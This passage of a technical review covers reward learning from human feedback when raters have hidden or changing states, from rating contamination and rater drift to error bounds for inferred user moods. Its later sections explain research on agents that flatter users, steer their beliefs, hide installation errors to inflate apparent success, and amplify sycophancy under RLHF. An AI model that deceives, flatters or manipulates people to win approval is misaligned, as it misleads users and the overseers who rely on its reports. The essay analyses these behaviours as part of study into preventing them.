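In *Decision contamination in the wild*, Vinson, Dale and Jones (2019) recount that experiment and look for contrast in 2.2 million Yelp ratings and over four million Amazon ratings. They measured each rating relative to the reviewer's average. On Yelp, this relative rating was 0.16 to 0.17 stars lower for each extra star in the previous rating, and 0.02 or 0.03 stars lower for each extra star in the rating seven reviews back. The previous rating explained about 2% of the variation on Yelp and 1.5% on Amazon.

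However, much of this effect may come from how the reviewer's average is calculated, because it leaves out the current rating but includes the previous one. For a reviewer with four reviews, which is about the mean on Yelp, an extra star on the previous review raises the average of the other three by a third of a star. The current rating then looks a third of a star lower relative to that average, even if the ratings are independent. The bias also fades with distance, because only people with at least eight reviews have one seven places back, and a single rating moves their average less. Vinson and colleagues found no effect after shuffling the reviews, but a shuffle that preserved this bias would still have shown a contrast, so theirs must have removed the bias and can't be used to check for it.

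Studies of annotators provide other evidence:

- Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found clear effects in both directions in three datasets.
- *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators answered two questions about each tweet. They labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but only 39.3% when a question about offensive language came before it.
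- In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reports giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row.

These effects are easier to handle than moods because the previous items and ratings are usually recorded. A developer can add them to the situation and estimate their influence. For example, if each star above 3 lowers the next rating by 0.2, a 3 that follows a 5 should count as 3.4. In *An Unsupervised Decontamination Procedure for Improving the Reliability of Human Judgments*, Mozer, Link and Pashler (2011) report that a similar correction significantly improved their estimates of people's impressions.

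### Do raters change from day to day?

A state that lasts for hours or days is harder to correct because nobody records it. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 Setswana tweets. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Tweet length and labelling speed made little difference.

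This could mean that the students' standards drifted apart over time. But the later batches also took much longer to complete, because the students had tests and deadlines, so the data can't separate the effect of the gap from fatigue. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 to as much as 1.9, and took this as a sign that students were labelling without much thought. Independent labels in the dataset's overall proportions would produce runs of about 1.6 on average, so the late runs are only slightly longer than chance would produce.

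Other annotators are steadier. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled uses of a rhetorical device in research papers and saw some items twice without warning. One annotator gave the same label both times to 61 of 80 repeated items, and the other to 67. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% for one group of papers between two batches labelled on different days, but stayed flat within each batch. Either a mood that lasts for a session or a permanent change of standard would produce this pattern. The standard may have changed because the researchers had analysed the first batch by then.

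The evidence closest to RLHF comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which ten people compared the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Random variation in choices could produce this rate without any change of mood. If a person with fixed rewards chooses the better response 80% of the time, two independent choices agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

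Whether such variation matters depends on whether it averages out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add a rater's state s to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the observed preference is an average over states:

P(y preferred to y′) = average over s of σ(r(y, s) − r(y′, s))

If raters' states vary independently around a stable norm, the variation acts like extra noise, and more labels help. If most raters are tired for months, the average shifts, and more labels only measure the shifted average more precisely. Shared states also make each label less informative. By the standard formula, 1,000 labels whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.01 are about as informative as 91 independent ones.

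Presenting items in random order gives partial protection, because a day when the rater is strict then lowers the ratings of every group of items by a similar amount. This distorts comparisons between groups less than it distorts absolute rates. Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) finds that when a language model rates a batch of items in one context, its ratings depend on the earlier ones, and that ratings can also differ from batch to batch.

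### Fixed types and goals in conversation

An agent can learn more about a user's hidden state from a conversation than from a list of ratings, because the user's replies may reveal the state and the agent can ask about it. Three recent papers study this with language models. In all three, a program simulates the user, and the hidden state is a learning style, a goal or a task rather than a mood.

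Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, assume that each user has a hidden type that stays fixed throughout the conversation. The agent sees only the conversation. The belief update is the one above without the first calculation, because types don't change:

new belief in type u ∝ P(reply | conversation so far, u) × old belief in type u

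In practice, another language model estimates the probabilities from the text.

The agent receives an extra reward whenever the estimated probability of the user's true type goes up. Suppose a student may prefer stories or hands-on activities, and the estimate starts at 0.5. If the agent asks which the student prefers and the answer raises the true type's probability to 0.95, the agent earns 0.45. The developer can calculate this reward during training because the program playing the student has an assigned type.

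Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that such a reward doesn't change the best policy. As with moving reward between the steps of an answer, this holds exactly only if the quantity whose increases are rewarded returns to zero at the end. If the conversation just stops, the increases add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so the agent keeps a bonus for having identified the type. Wan and colleagues gave the extra reward a weight of 9 in the teaching task, so this bonus may well have affected the agent's aim.

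They compared three versions of the reward with ordinary training. Gemini 1.5 Pro, another language model, judged which of two conversations was better:

| Extra reward at each turn | Wins on personalisation | Wins on conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the probability of the true type | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Increase in the logarithm of that probability | 74% | 57.5% |
| The probability itself, less a constant | 63% | 40.5% |

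All three versions made the teaching more personal, but only the second also improved the conversation. The third rewards the agent again at every turn once it knows the type, and agents trained on it learned to prolong the conversation.

A fourth version rewarded confidence in any type, whether or not that type was correct. Agents trained on it tried to make every student look like the same type. In one conversation, the teacher insisted on hands-on activities although the student had asked for stories.

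An agent can also learn to deal with a hidden state without calculating a belief about it. In *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study users with a fixed hidden goal, such as a document they want written. The agent has to work out the goal implicitly from the conversation. It is trained on a single score given at the end, which doesn't show which of its questions helped.

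The method therefore trains a second model to score each turn so that the scores together predict the outcome. It then divides the outcome among the turns in proportion to the exponential of each turn's score. If three turns score 2, 1 and 0 and the outcome is 0.8, they receive about 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07.

The table shows results for a small language model with three billion parameters, using one of three training algorithms:

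| Task and measure | Before training | Same reward for every turn | Random division | Learned division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring, correct answers (%) | 25.8 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Writing, overlap with the intended document | 25.0 | 37.4 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| Medical advice, diagnosis score | 25.5 | 65.1 | 63.2 | 69.2 |

The learned division also beat a shared reward when used with the other two algorithms, though in one case the gain in maths was only 0.3 points. Because whole-conversation scores don't determine the reward for each turn, Wang and colleagues also asked three experts to pick the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. The learned rewards matched 48 of the 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. The agent's guess about the user's goal was never tested directly, so better writing or reasoning could also explain the better outcomes.

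### When the user's intent changes

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) studies a state that changes during the conversation. The state is the user's intent, which the agent sees only through the messages. It consists of a task, such as finding a restaurant, and details, such as the city. At each turn, the user may reveal a new detail ("I am vegan"), change an old one (from New York to Brooklyn) or switch to a related task, such as booking a table.

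To test existing models, Tack and colleagues take a problem with a known answer and work backwards from it. They invent earlier tasks and details that lead up to the problem, so the last turn always asks for the original answer and the usual checker can mark it. A script writes the user's messages in the main tests. The table gives the accuracy of GPT 5.5 on the original problems and after six changes of intent, two of each kind:

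| Type of problem | Original | After six changes |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80% | 71% |
| Web search | 65% | 57% |
| Software repair | 86% | 80% |

OpenAI has released stronger models since the paper appeared in July 2026, and they may do better.

In maths, accuracy fell most after task switches. It was 87.5% after two switches alone, compared with 96% after two new details and 97% after two changed details. In a separate test, GPT 5.1 correctly stated the user's current intent 98% of the time after two new details and 96% after two changed details, but only 82% after two switches.

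These users announce every change in words, so the agent can determine their current intent from the conversation alone, much as a deterministic decoder would. A mood is harder to track because a frustrated user may never mention their frustration.

Knowing the state also isn't always enough to restore accuracy. Tack and colleagues gave GPT 5.5 a correct summary of the user's intent at every turn. On database queries with task switches, this raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% on the original problems. About a third of the loss therefore remained.

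## How do errors in the inferred state affect the learned reward?

The assistant that tracked its user's mood started with the correct values for how often moods change and how often frustrated users write curt replies. A real developer has to estimate these values from conversations in which nobody recorded the mood. Errors in the estimates make the beliefs about mood wrong, so the developer misreads people's comparisons. Zolnouri and Cayci analyse how an error passes from each stage to the next.

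In this model, the hidden state describes the whole interaction, whereas in a PORMDP only the reward depends on something hidden. The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and each state produces a noisy observation. The agent never sees a reward, and people only compare trajectories. The sets of states and observations are both finite, so the developer has to sort replies into categories, such as curt and not curt.

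### From conversations to a reward

The developer first needs a model of how moods change and how they affect replies. Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates such a model by alternating between two steps.

The expectation step uses the current estimate of the model to calculate the probability of each mood at each turn, given the whole conversation. Unlike beliefs, these probabilities also depend on later replies. In the earlier example, a curt reply lowered the chance that the user was content from 0.62 to 0.35. If the next reply is also curt, the chance that the user was content when giving the first curt reply drops to 0.23.

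The maximisation step re-estimates the model, treating these probabilities as fractions of an observation. Suppose the chance of frustration over four turns is 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3, and the second and third replies are curt. The chances of frustration add up to 2.0 turns, and 1.5 of these had curt replies, so the new estimate is that frustrated users are curt 75% of the time. For content users, the estimate is 0.5 out of 2.0, or 25%. The step re-estimates the chances of moving between moods in the same way, from pairs of neighbouring turns. The developer repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

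Zolnouri and Cayci use a version in which the second step only moves the estimates in the direction that improves the fit. They prove that the estimates converge to the truth if they start close enough to it, but with limited data they stop some distance away. The estimates converge faster when the replies reveal more. If the replies carry half as much information about the model as seeing the moods would, each round removes about half of the error, and if they carry 5% as much, about 5%.

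EM doesn't use the comparisons, so it finds whatever hidden state best explains the replies. That could be the topic of the conversation rather than the user's mood. A PORMDP can represent a mood that changes the user's judgements without changing their replies, but EM can't detect one.

The developer next runs the belief update along both trajectories in each comparison. Every trajectory starts from the same known distribution over states, so this analysis does not carry a mood over from one trajectory to the next.

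The developer then uses the beliefs to compute a list of features for each trajectory. One feature might count the clear steps that the user reads while frustrated, with a clear step adding 0.8 if the chance of frustration at that point is 0.8. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the developer finds the weights that make people's choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

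This fit assumes that people's choices depend on averages over moods rather than on their actual mood. If that assumption is wrong, the developer can underestimate the gap between two answers even when every belief is correct, as the earlier example of an answer worth 0 or 4 showed. Zolnouri and Cayci's error bound doesn't cover this mistake.

### How a wrong belief distorts the reward

Suppose frustration lowers an answer's score by 0.5 points for each clear step the user reads while frustrated, and two answers have four clear steps each. Based on the replies, the chance of frustration is 80% at every step of answer A and 20% at every step of answer B. On average, the user reads 3.2 clear steps of A while frustrated, but only 0.8 of B. The difference of 2.4 steps lowers A's score by 1.2 points relative to B's, so people prefer B 77% of the time.

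Now suppose the developer's model understates how differently frustrated and content users write, and so gives beliefs of 60% and 40%. The difference is then only 0.8 steps. To explain the same 77%, each frustrated step has to cost 1.5 points, three times the true figure. Overconfident beliefs have the opposite effect:

| Believed chance of frustration, A and B | Difference in frustrated steps | Estimated cost per step |
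|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (correct) | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 100% and 0% | 4.0 | 0.3 |

Collecting more comparisons does not correct this. With the 60% and 40% beliefs, the estimated cost is about 1.5 after 100 comparisons and after 10,000, but the standard error falls from 0.3 to 0.03, so the developer becomes confident in a wrong estimate.

Testing the reward on new comparisons of the same kind may not reveal the mistake either, because the wrong beliefs and the wrong cost together predict the correct 77%. The mistake shows up when the developer changes only one of them. For example, an accurate state model combined with the old reward predicts that people prefer B 97% of the time.

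### When do belief errors stay small?

Every belief update starts from the previous belief, so errors can build up over a conversation. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay bounded if

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

The two coefficients, which are unrelated to the link factor κ, measure how much probability distributions overlap. The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two current states. It is 1 if the current state has no effect on the next one, and 0 if some pair of states can never lead to the same next state. κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states.

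The average error in the belief after t turns is then at most

(1 − α^t)/(1 − α) × one-step error

The one-step error is proportional to the errors in the estimated model. If κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, then α = 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, and the accumulated error is at most 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 times the one-step error. These coefficients arise, for example, when users have two moods that each persist with probability 0.6, and write curt replies 25% of the time in one mood and 75% in the other. If the one-step error is 0.03, the bound is 0.03, 0.045 and 0.0525 on the first three turns, and never exceeds 0.06.

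The influence of past moods must fade over time, because this removes old errors from the inferred state. If moods persist from one turn to the next with probability 0.6 and the estimated probability of frustration is off by 0.10, the error shrinks to 0.02 by the next turn, before the assistant sees the reply. If moods never changed, the error would still be 0.10.

A reply can also magnify an error in the inferred state. Suppose content users say thank you 40% of the time and frustrated users 2% of the time. If the correct probability that a user is content is 0.05 and the assistant's estimate is 0.01, the error is 0.04. After a thank-you, the correct probability rises to 0.51 and the assistant's estimate to 0.17, so the error grows to 0.34. The factor 4 − 3κ_Φ accounts for the worst case of this magnification, so it is larger when replies reveal more about the mood. But EM depends on replies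 that reveal the mood, so the data that help the developer estimate the model also make the stability condition harder to meet.

The condition fails for the slowly changing mood from the earlier example. Each mood persists with probability 0.8, so the distribution of the next mood is (0.8, 0.2) from one mood and (0.2, 0.8) from the other, which gives κ_P = 0.4. Content users write curt replies 20% of the time and frustrated users 60%, so κ_Φ = 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Therefore α = 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.32. With these reply rates, the condition holds only if moods persist with probability below about 0.73, which means they last less than four turns on average. It can never hold for a fixed learning style or goal, because κ_P is then 0.

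However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, use a weaker condition, (1 − κ_P)(2 − κ_Φ) < 1, for a correct model that starts from the wrong belief. For the slow mood, the left side is 0.84, so the condition holds and the effect of a wrong starting belief fades. Zolnouri and Cayci need a stricter condition because a wrong model adds a new error at every turn.

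With two moods, these new errors also stay bounded. The log-odds of frustration are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of contentment. When two beliefs are updated with the same reply probabilities, a reply changes their log-odds by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. Accounting for a possible mood change then shrinks the gap to at most 0.6 of its size if moods persist with probability 0.8.

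Suppose the developer's only mistake is to think that frustrated users are curt 50% of the time instead of 60%. Each reply then adds at most 0.223 to the gap, so the gap never exceeds 0.223/(1 − 0.6) = 0.56. The estimated chance of frustration is therefore off by at most 0.14, however long the conversation, even though α is 1.32.

A developer can calculate κ_P and κ_Φ from the fitted model, as Zolnouri and Cayci suggest, instead of using their more pessimistic general formulas. But if the fitted model underestimates how long moods last, it may pass a test that the true process would fail. Passing also doesn't guarantee a small error. In the paper's four-state example, α is 0.88, so the accumulated error could be more than eight times the one-step error.

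### More labels or a better state model?

The final bound on the error in the reward weights has three parts. Leaving out logarithms, it is

C₁ × √(d/N) + C₂ × ε/√ζ + C₃ × √ζ

Here d is the number of features, N is the number of comparisons and ε is the average error in the beliefs. C₁, C₂ and C₃ depend on the length of the trajectories and how large the rewards can be.

The first part of the bound is sampling error, which halves when the developer collects four times as many comparisons. The second is model error, which comes from the wrong beliefs and does not shrink with more comparisons. The third is regularisation bias. The bound gives more weight to errors in features that vary a lot between the compared trajectories, and ζ adds a minimum weight for every feature. A small ζ increases the model error, while a large one increases the regularisation bias. Zolnouri and Cayci make ζ roughly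 proportional to ε, so that both shrink as √ε.

More labels are therefore worth collecting until the sampling error is about as large as the other two parts, which happens when N is of order 1/ε. After that, the developer should improve the state model. Halving the remaining error requires cutting ε to a quarter. At best, ε falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of conversations used for EM, so this takes about 16 times as many conversations. But they need no labels, and a deployed assistant may already have them.

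To find out whether errors in the inferred state or too few comparisons affect the learned reward more, a developer could fit several state models to different samples of conversations, then fit a reward with each, using the same comparisons. If the reward weights differ more between state models than between random halves of the comparisons, buying more labels is probably a poor use of money. This test can't detect an error that all the state models share, so it would also help to ask some users how they feel and compare their answers with the states the models infer.

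*RENEW* (2026) applies the same Bradley–Terry formula to comparisons, but uses them to improve the dynamics model, which predicts what happens next, rather than to learn a reward. This may be harder for moods, because people would have to judge whether a predicted change of mood is realistic.

Sometimes the developer can avoid inferring the state. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez et al., 2025) uses a finite automaton, similar to a reward machine, to track which subtasks an agent has completed. The automaton's state determines which of two trajectories is closer to completing the task, and the agent learns a reward from these rankings. The agent knows the automaton's state exactly, so inference errors can't affect the learned reward. The method uses no human feedback and doesn't model moods, but it could suit preferences that follow a known rule, such as defining a term before using it.

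The three-part bound is more useful for showing where errors come from than for predicting their size. In the paper's reward experiment, the smallest belief error ε is 0.05. With those settings, the second and third parts of the bound add up to about 8, but the limits on the weights and features already rule out an error above about 4. Even with unlimited comparisons, ε would have to fall below about 0.01 for the bound to improve on that limit.

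The guarantee for ε is also weak when trajectories are short. If α is 0.5 and there are 1,000 comparisons, the 95% bound on the belief error is more than 1, the largest error possible, unless the trajectories have more than 70 steps. But C₁ and C₂ grow exponentially with trajectory length, because the logistic link saturates.

Zolnouri and Cayci also convert their result into a bound on the error in the estimated value of the policy that produced the data. This bound is never tighter than the one that follows from the limit on the weights alone, because its regularisation part already equals the largest difference in value that two allowed reward functions could produce.

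### What the experiments tested

Zolnouri and Cayci tested each stage separately on artificial data. The first experiment compared beliefs from a correct model with beliefs from a slightly wrong one. The models had 20 hidden states, and each conversation lasted 25 steps. The belief error rose and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. It levelled off at a higher value when α was larger, and grew roughly in proportion to the error in the model.

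The second experiment tested EM on five models with 25 hidden states and α close to 0.5. Each of the 50 trials used 80,000 trajectories of 200 steps (16 million steps in total), plus another 25,000 trajectories to set the scale of the updates. After 20 rounds, the median error had fallen to 42% of its starting value, compared with 29% for a reference version with almost no sampling error. Zolnouri and Cayci had selected models that met their conditions and started EM near the truth, so the result does not show how often EM would succeed on an arbitrary model.

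The third experiment tested how belief errors affect the learned reward. It added errors of a chosen size, from 0.05 to 0.30, to the features, without estimating a state model or calculating any beliefs. It fitted five reward weights to between 10 and 50,000 simulated comparisons. Over 100 trials per setting, the median error in the learned reward fell as the number of comparisons grew, and was generally larger when the belief error was larger.

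Part of the second pattern may come from how the experiment measured error. The measure includes ζ, which was about seven times as large for a belief error of 0.30 as for one of 0.05, so the same mistake in the weights could count up to 2.7 times as much at the larger error. When error was measured as the ordinary distance between the true and estimated weights, some of the curves crossed. Zolnouri and Cayci caution against overinterpreting these crossings and say that the broad pattern is the same.

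No experiment covered the whole process from conversations to a learned reward, and none used human comparisons. The theory requires the reward to be linear in known features, although Zolnouri and Cayci say an extra error term could account for other rewards. They extend the stability result to neural networks, but only to very wide ones whose weights stay close to their starting values during training. They acknowledge that their stability condition can be too strict when states change slowly or almost deterministically, and that it may hold only for models close to the true one.

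The analysis is also limited because it compares the correct and estimated beliefs on the same recorded conversation. This suits a developer who learns a reward from a fixed dataset, but once the assistant acts on its beliefs, a wrong belief can also change the conversation. For example, an assistant that mistakes a frustrated user for a content one may keep giving the explanations that frustrate them.

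## What if the agent can change the state that produces the feedback?

An assistant that reads a user's mood correctly can still misuse that knowledge. In a PORMDP, the agent's actions affect the user's internal state, which affects the reward, and the agent maximises the total reward. Under this objective, reward gained by improving the user's mood counts the same as reward gained by doing better work.

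Suppose a user asks an assistant four questions, and a correct answer is worth 1. On the first question only, the assistant can praise the user instead of answering properly. The praise is worth just 0.2, but it puts the user in a good mood, which adds 0.5 to the reward at every later turn:

| First turn | Rewards | Total | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 73% |
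| Flattery | 0.2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 4.7 | 75% |

Flattery lowers the feedback score by 0.8 at first and raises it by 0.5 at each later turn, so it increases the total in any conversation of at least three turns. A better learning algorithm only learns to flatter sooner, because the honest policy has a regret of 0.7 per conversation. Comparing whole conversations doesn't help either, since users prefer the flattering one 67% of the time.

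Comparing single answers at the same point in a conversation helps here. Users choose the correct first answer over the flattery 69% of the time, and at later turns their good mood affects both answers equally, so it cancels out. An agent that learns from these comparisons one answer at a time isn't rewarded for putting users in a good mood. But this works only if people prefer the correct answer to begin with.

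### Which of the person's reward functions should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes a person's cognitive state, θ, part of the model's state. This includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect the person's judgement. Each θ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change θ. In a PORMDP, a step is always evaluated by the person's state at the time, but in this model the developer has to choose between the person's judgement before, during and after the agent's influence.

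In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who rates each further one at +100. The paper compares eight objectives:

| Objective | What the agent maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Reward as the person judges it at each moment | Converting Bob pays off from three steps on |
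| Final reward | Reward as the person judges it at the end | Converting Bob pays off even in one step |
| Initial reward | Reward as the person judged it at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, the agent keeps him one |
| Natural shifts reward | Reward as the person would have judged it without the AI | Ignores improvements in judgement that the AI could bring about, and can still favour harmful influence |
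| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without changing how the person develops | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next reward only | Can still favour clickbait, and rules out useful planning |
| Privileged reward | Reward under one function the developer considers correct | The developer has to know which function is correct |
| ParetoUD | Benefit under every reward function the person could come to have, with none worse off than under inaction | Often allows only inaction |

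Even the initial-reward objective can push a person away from their initial state. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet but would dislike the life. An agent that maximises his initial reward encourages him to become one, and he then rates every step at −10.

Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't solve the problem. An agent that plans only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, but it will choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. An agent that plans further ahead avoids clickbait but converts Bob.

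In the flattery example, the user in either mood values a correct answer 0.8 more than flattery, so both of the user's reward functions favour answering correctly, as do six of the eight objectives. Real-time reward favours flattery by 4.7 to 4, and final reward favours it by 5.2 to 4, because the good mood raises the user's score for all four turns. Carroll and colleagues liken real-time reward to recommender systems that maximise clicks, and final reward to standard RLHF, though they note that standard RLHF also resembles myopic reward.

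### Teaching and flattery can look the same

Some influence is welcome, and Carroll and colleagues point out that changing people may be the main purpose of a tutoring or therapy system. Suppose the assistant uses the first turn to explain some notation instead of flattering the user. The lesson is worth 0.2 on that turn, and each later answer is worth 0.5 more because the user understands it better. These values are the same as for flattery, but many users would want the lesson. If the user's understanding counts as part of θ, the six objectives that reject flattery also reject the lesson.

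The paper makes the same point with Bob's example, where a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. The right objective therefore can't always be determined from the mathematics alone. A developer could treat knowledge as part of the situation and mood as part of the person's reward function. Most of the six objectives would then allow the lesson and still rule out flattery, but only because the developer has already decided which kind of influence is acceptable.

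ParetoUD avoids this decision by allowing influence only when the result is at least as good as inaction under every reward function the person could have. A developer applying it would need to know those functions and how the agent can change them. The analysis assumes this knowledge, but people's labels often leave even their current state ambiguous.

### When people see only part of what happened

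An agent can also get better ratings by changing what people believe about its work, without changing their mood or values. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a person who sees only part of a trajectory and judges it by a belief about the rest. The apparent return of a trajectory is

G_obs(τ) = average of G(τ′), with τ′ drawn from the person's belief after seeing the visible part of τ

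Standard RLHF learns G_obs instead of the true return G. The person overestimates a trajectory if G_obs is higher than G and underestimates it if G_obs is lower. The paper defines two kinds of bad behaviour relative to the truly best policy:

- Deceptive inflation means that a policy increases average overestimation and looks better than the best policy.
- Overjustification means that a policy reduces average underestimation but is truly worse than the best policy.

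Suppose each trajectory always looks the same to the person, and RLHF selects a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but is worse. The paper proves that this policy must show at least one of the two behaviours. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. This difference is larger for the selected policy than for the best one, so the selected policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

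In the paper's example, an assistant installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts 1 more point. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. The user sees only a log, and if it mentions only the drivers, they think it equally likely that the assistant stopped there or hid a failure.

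| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and report errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. If the user were more than 83% sure that a short log meant a hidden failure, RLHF would select honest reporting instead.

But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose only 10% of attempts succeed, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, and the user is 90% sure that a short log means a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the user values it at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5, and the user values it correctly. RLHF therefore selects the open attempt. This is overjustification, in which the assistant chooses a worse option to show that it isn't hiding anything.

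### Can a model of the person's belief fix this?

If the developer knows the person's belief, they can look for a return function whose averages under that belief explain the comparisons. The remaining ambiguity is the set of changes to the return function that step rewards could produce and that average to zero under every belief the person might form. Lang and colleagues show that comparisons determine the return function up to a constant if and only if this set contains only zero.

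In the CUDA example, some ambiguity remains because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the user thinks the two cases are equally likely, values of 0 points without suppression and 20 with it would explain the comparisons as well as the true value of 10 for both. An agent that learned the wrong values would hide errors even though the developer had modelled the user's belief correctly.

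In a second example, the assistant installs Python and can then add NumPy, a package for calculations. A quiet success with NumPy produces the same log as not trying to install it, but every other outcome has its own log. Comparing a visible failure with Python to one without it gives the value of Python, and therefore the value of stopping after Python. The value of a quiet success can then be worked out from the ambiguous log. This leaves no ambiguity in the return function, and small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in it.

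This solution relies on adding up step rewards, and Lang and colleagues assume that the person has no changing internal state. If a mood could make the reward depend on the whole history in an arbitrary way, the two failures would no longer determine the value of stopping, and the ambiguity would return.

They also used simulated choices to test four settings of the two examples. Standard RLHF never found the truly best policy. The version that modelled the person's belief found it in three settings, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck, because the comparisons had not determined the return function.

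Nobody can write down a real person's probabilities for every possible trajectory. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe a belief as a list of how strongly the person thinks each feature is present. In an experiment they cite, evaluators watching a video thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knows about this mistake can treat the evaluators' praise as praise for grasping.

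For example, suppose a reader cares whether an answer is correct and whether it is fluent, but believes that every fluent answer is correct and every clumsy one is wrong. Their ratings then reveal only the combined value they place on the two features. Their rating of one answer they recognise as fluent but wrong is enough to separate the two values. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the answers they see span all the combinations of features that can occur.

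The developer doesn't need to know the person's exact features. A broader model can replace the true one if it leaves no ambiguity of its own and can represent every return function the true model allows, along with the resulting feedback. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large AI model's internal representations, but they haven't tested this.

### Changing how people answer

A developer can also try to make people's answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in the driving-game study described earlier. They taught all participants the game's reward function, then encouraged some groups to judge short drives by total reward and others by the quality of the decisions. Control groups got no such encouragement.

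| Intervention | People per group | Effect on judging by total reward | Effect on judging by decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each drive's score on the criterion | 39–43 | significant | significant |
| Training in the same game | 10 | significant | significant |
| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | significant | none |
| Changing only the question | 9 | significant but small | not significant |

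The researchers suspect that participants were tired from learning to assess decision quality and then learning a new game. The groups were also small, except in the first experiment. That experiment's approach isn't practical outside the laboratory because it requires already knowing the reward.

The interventions usually, but not always, improved the learned rewards. Rewards learned from people trained to judge by total reward produced good driving less often than rewards learned from the control group. In a version of the game with random outcomes, one new question was meant to make people consider where a drive would leave them. It had no significant effect on their use of that criterion, but it significantly shifted their answers towards decision quality.

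These interventions aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. The researchers could compare the answers with a reward function they had taught. A developer has no such reference for real users, so it would be hard to tell whether training had made their answers more accurate or changed what they wanted.

### Does training on approval produce flattery?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can amplify a bias in comparisons, here towards sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. Suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user's mistake to one that corrects it 73% of the time. The reward model then scores agreement 1 point higher than correction. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales, where β is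 the strength of training. If the original model agrees with the mistake 30% of the time, it does so 54% of the time after training with β = 1, and 76% with β = 2. If raters favoured corrections by the same margin, agreement would fall to 14% with β = 1.

To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing a user's mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point would bring agreement back to 30%. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and they didn't test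 it in training.

The bias toward agreement in human preference data may be modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in three datasets agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer, the preferred answer agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. Often the user was right, so agreement was appropriate. But when the user made a mistaken moral claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the risk depends heavily on who gives the feedback and how.

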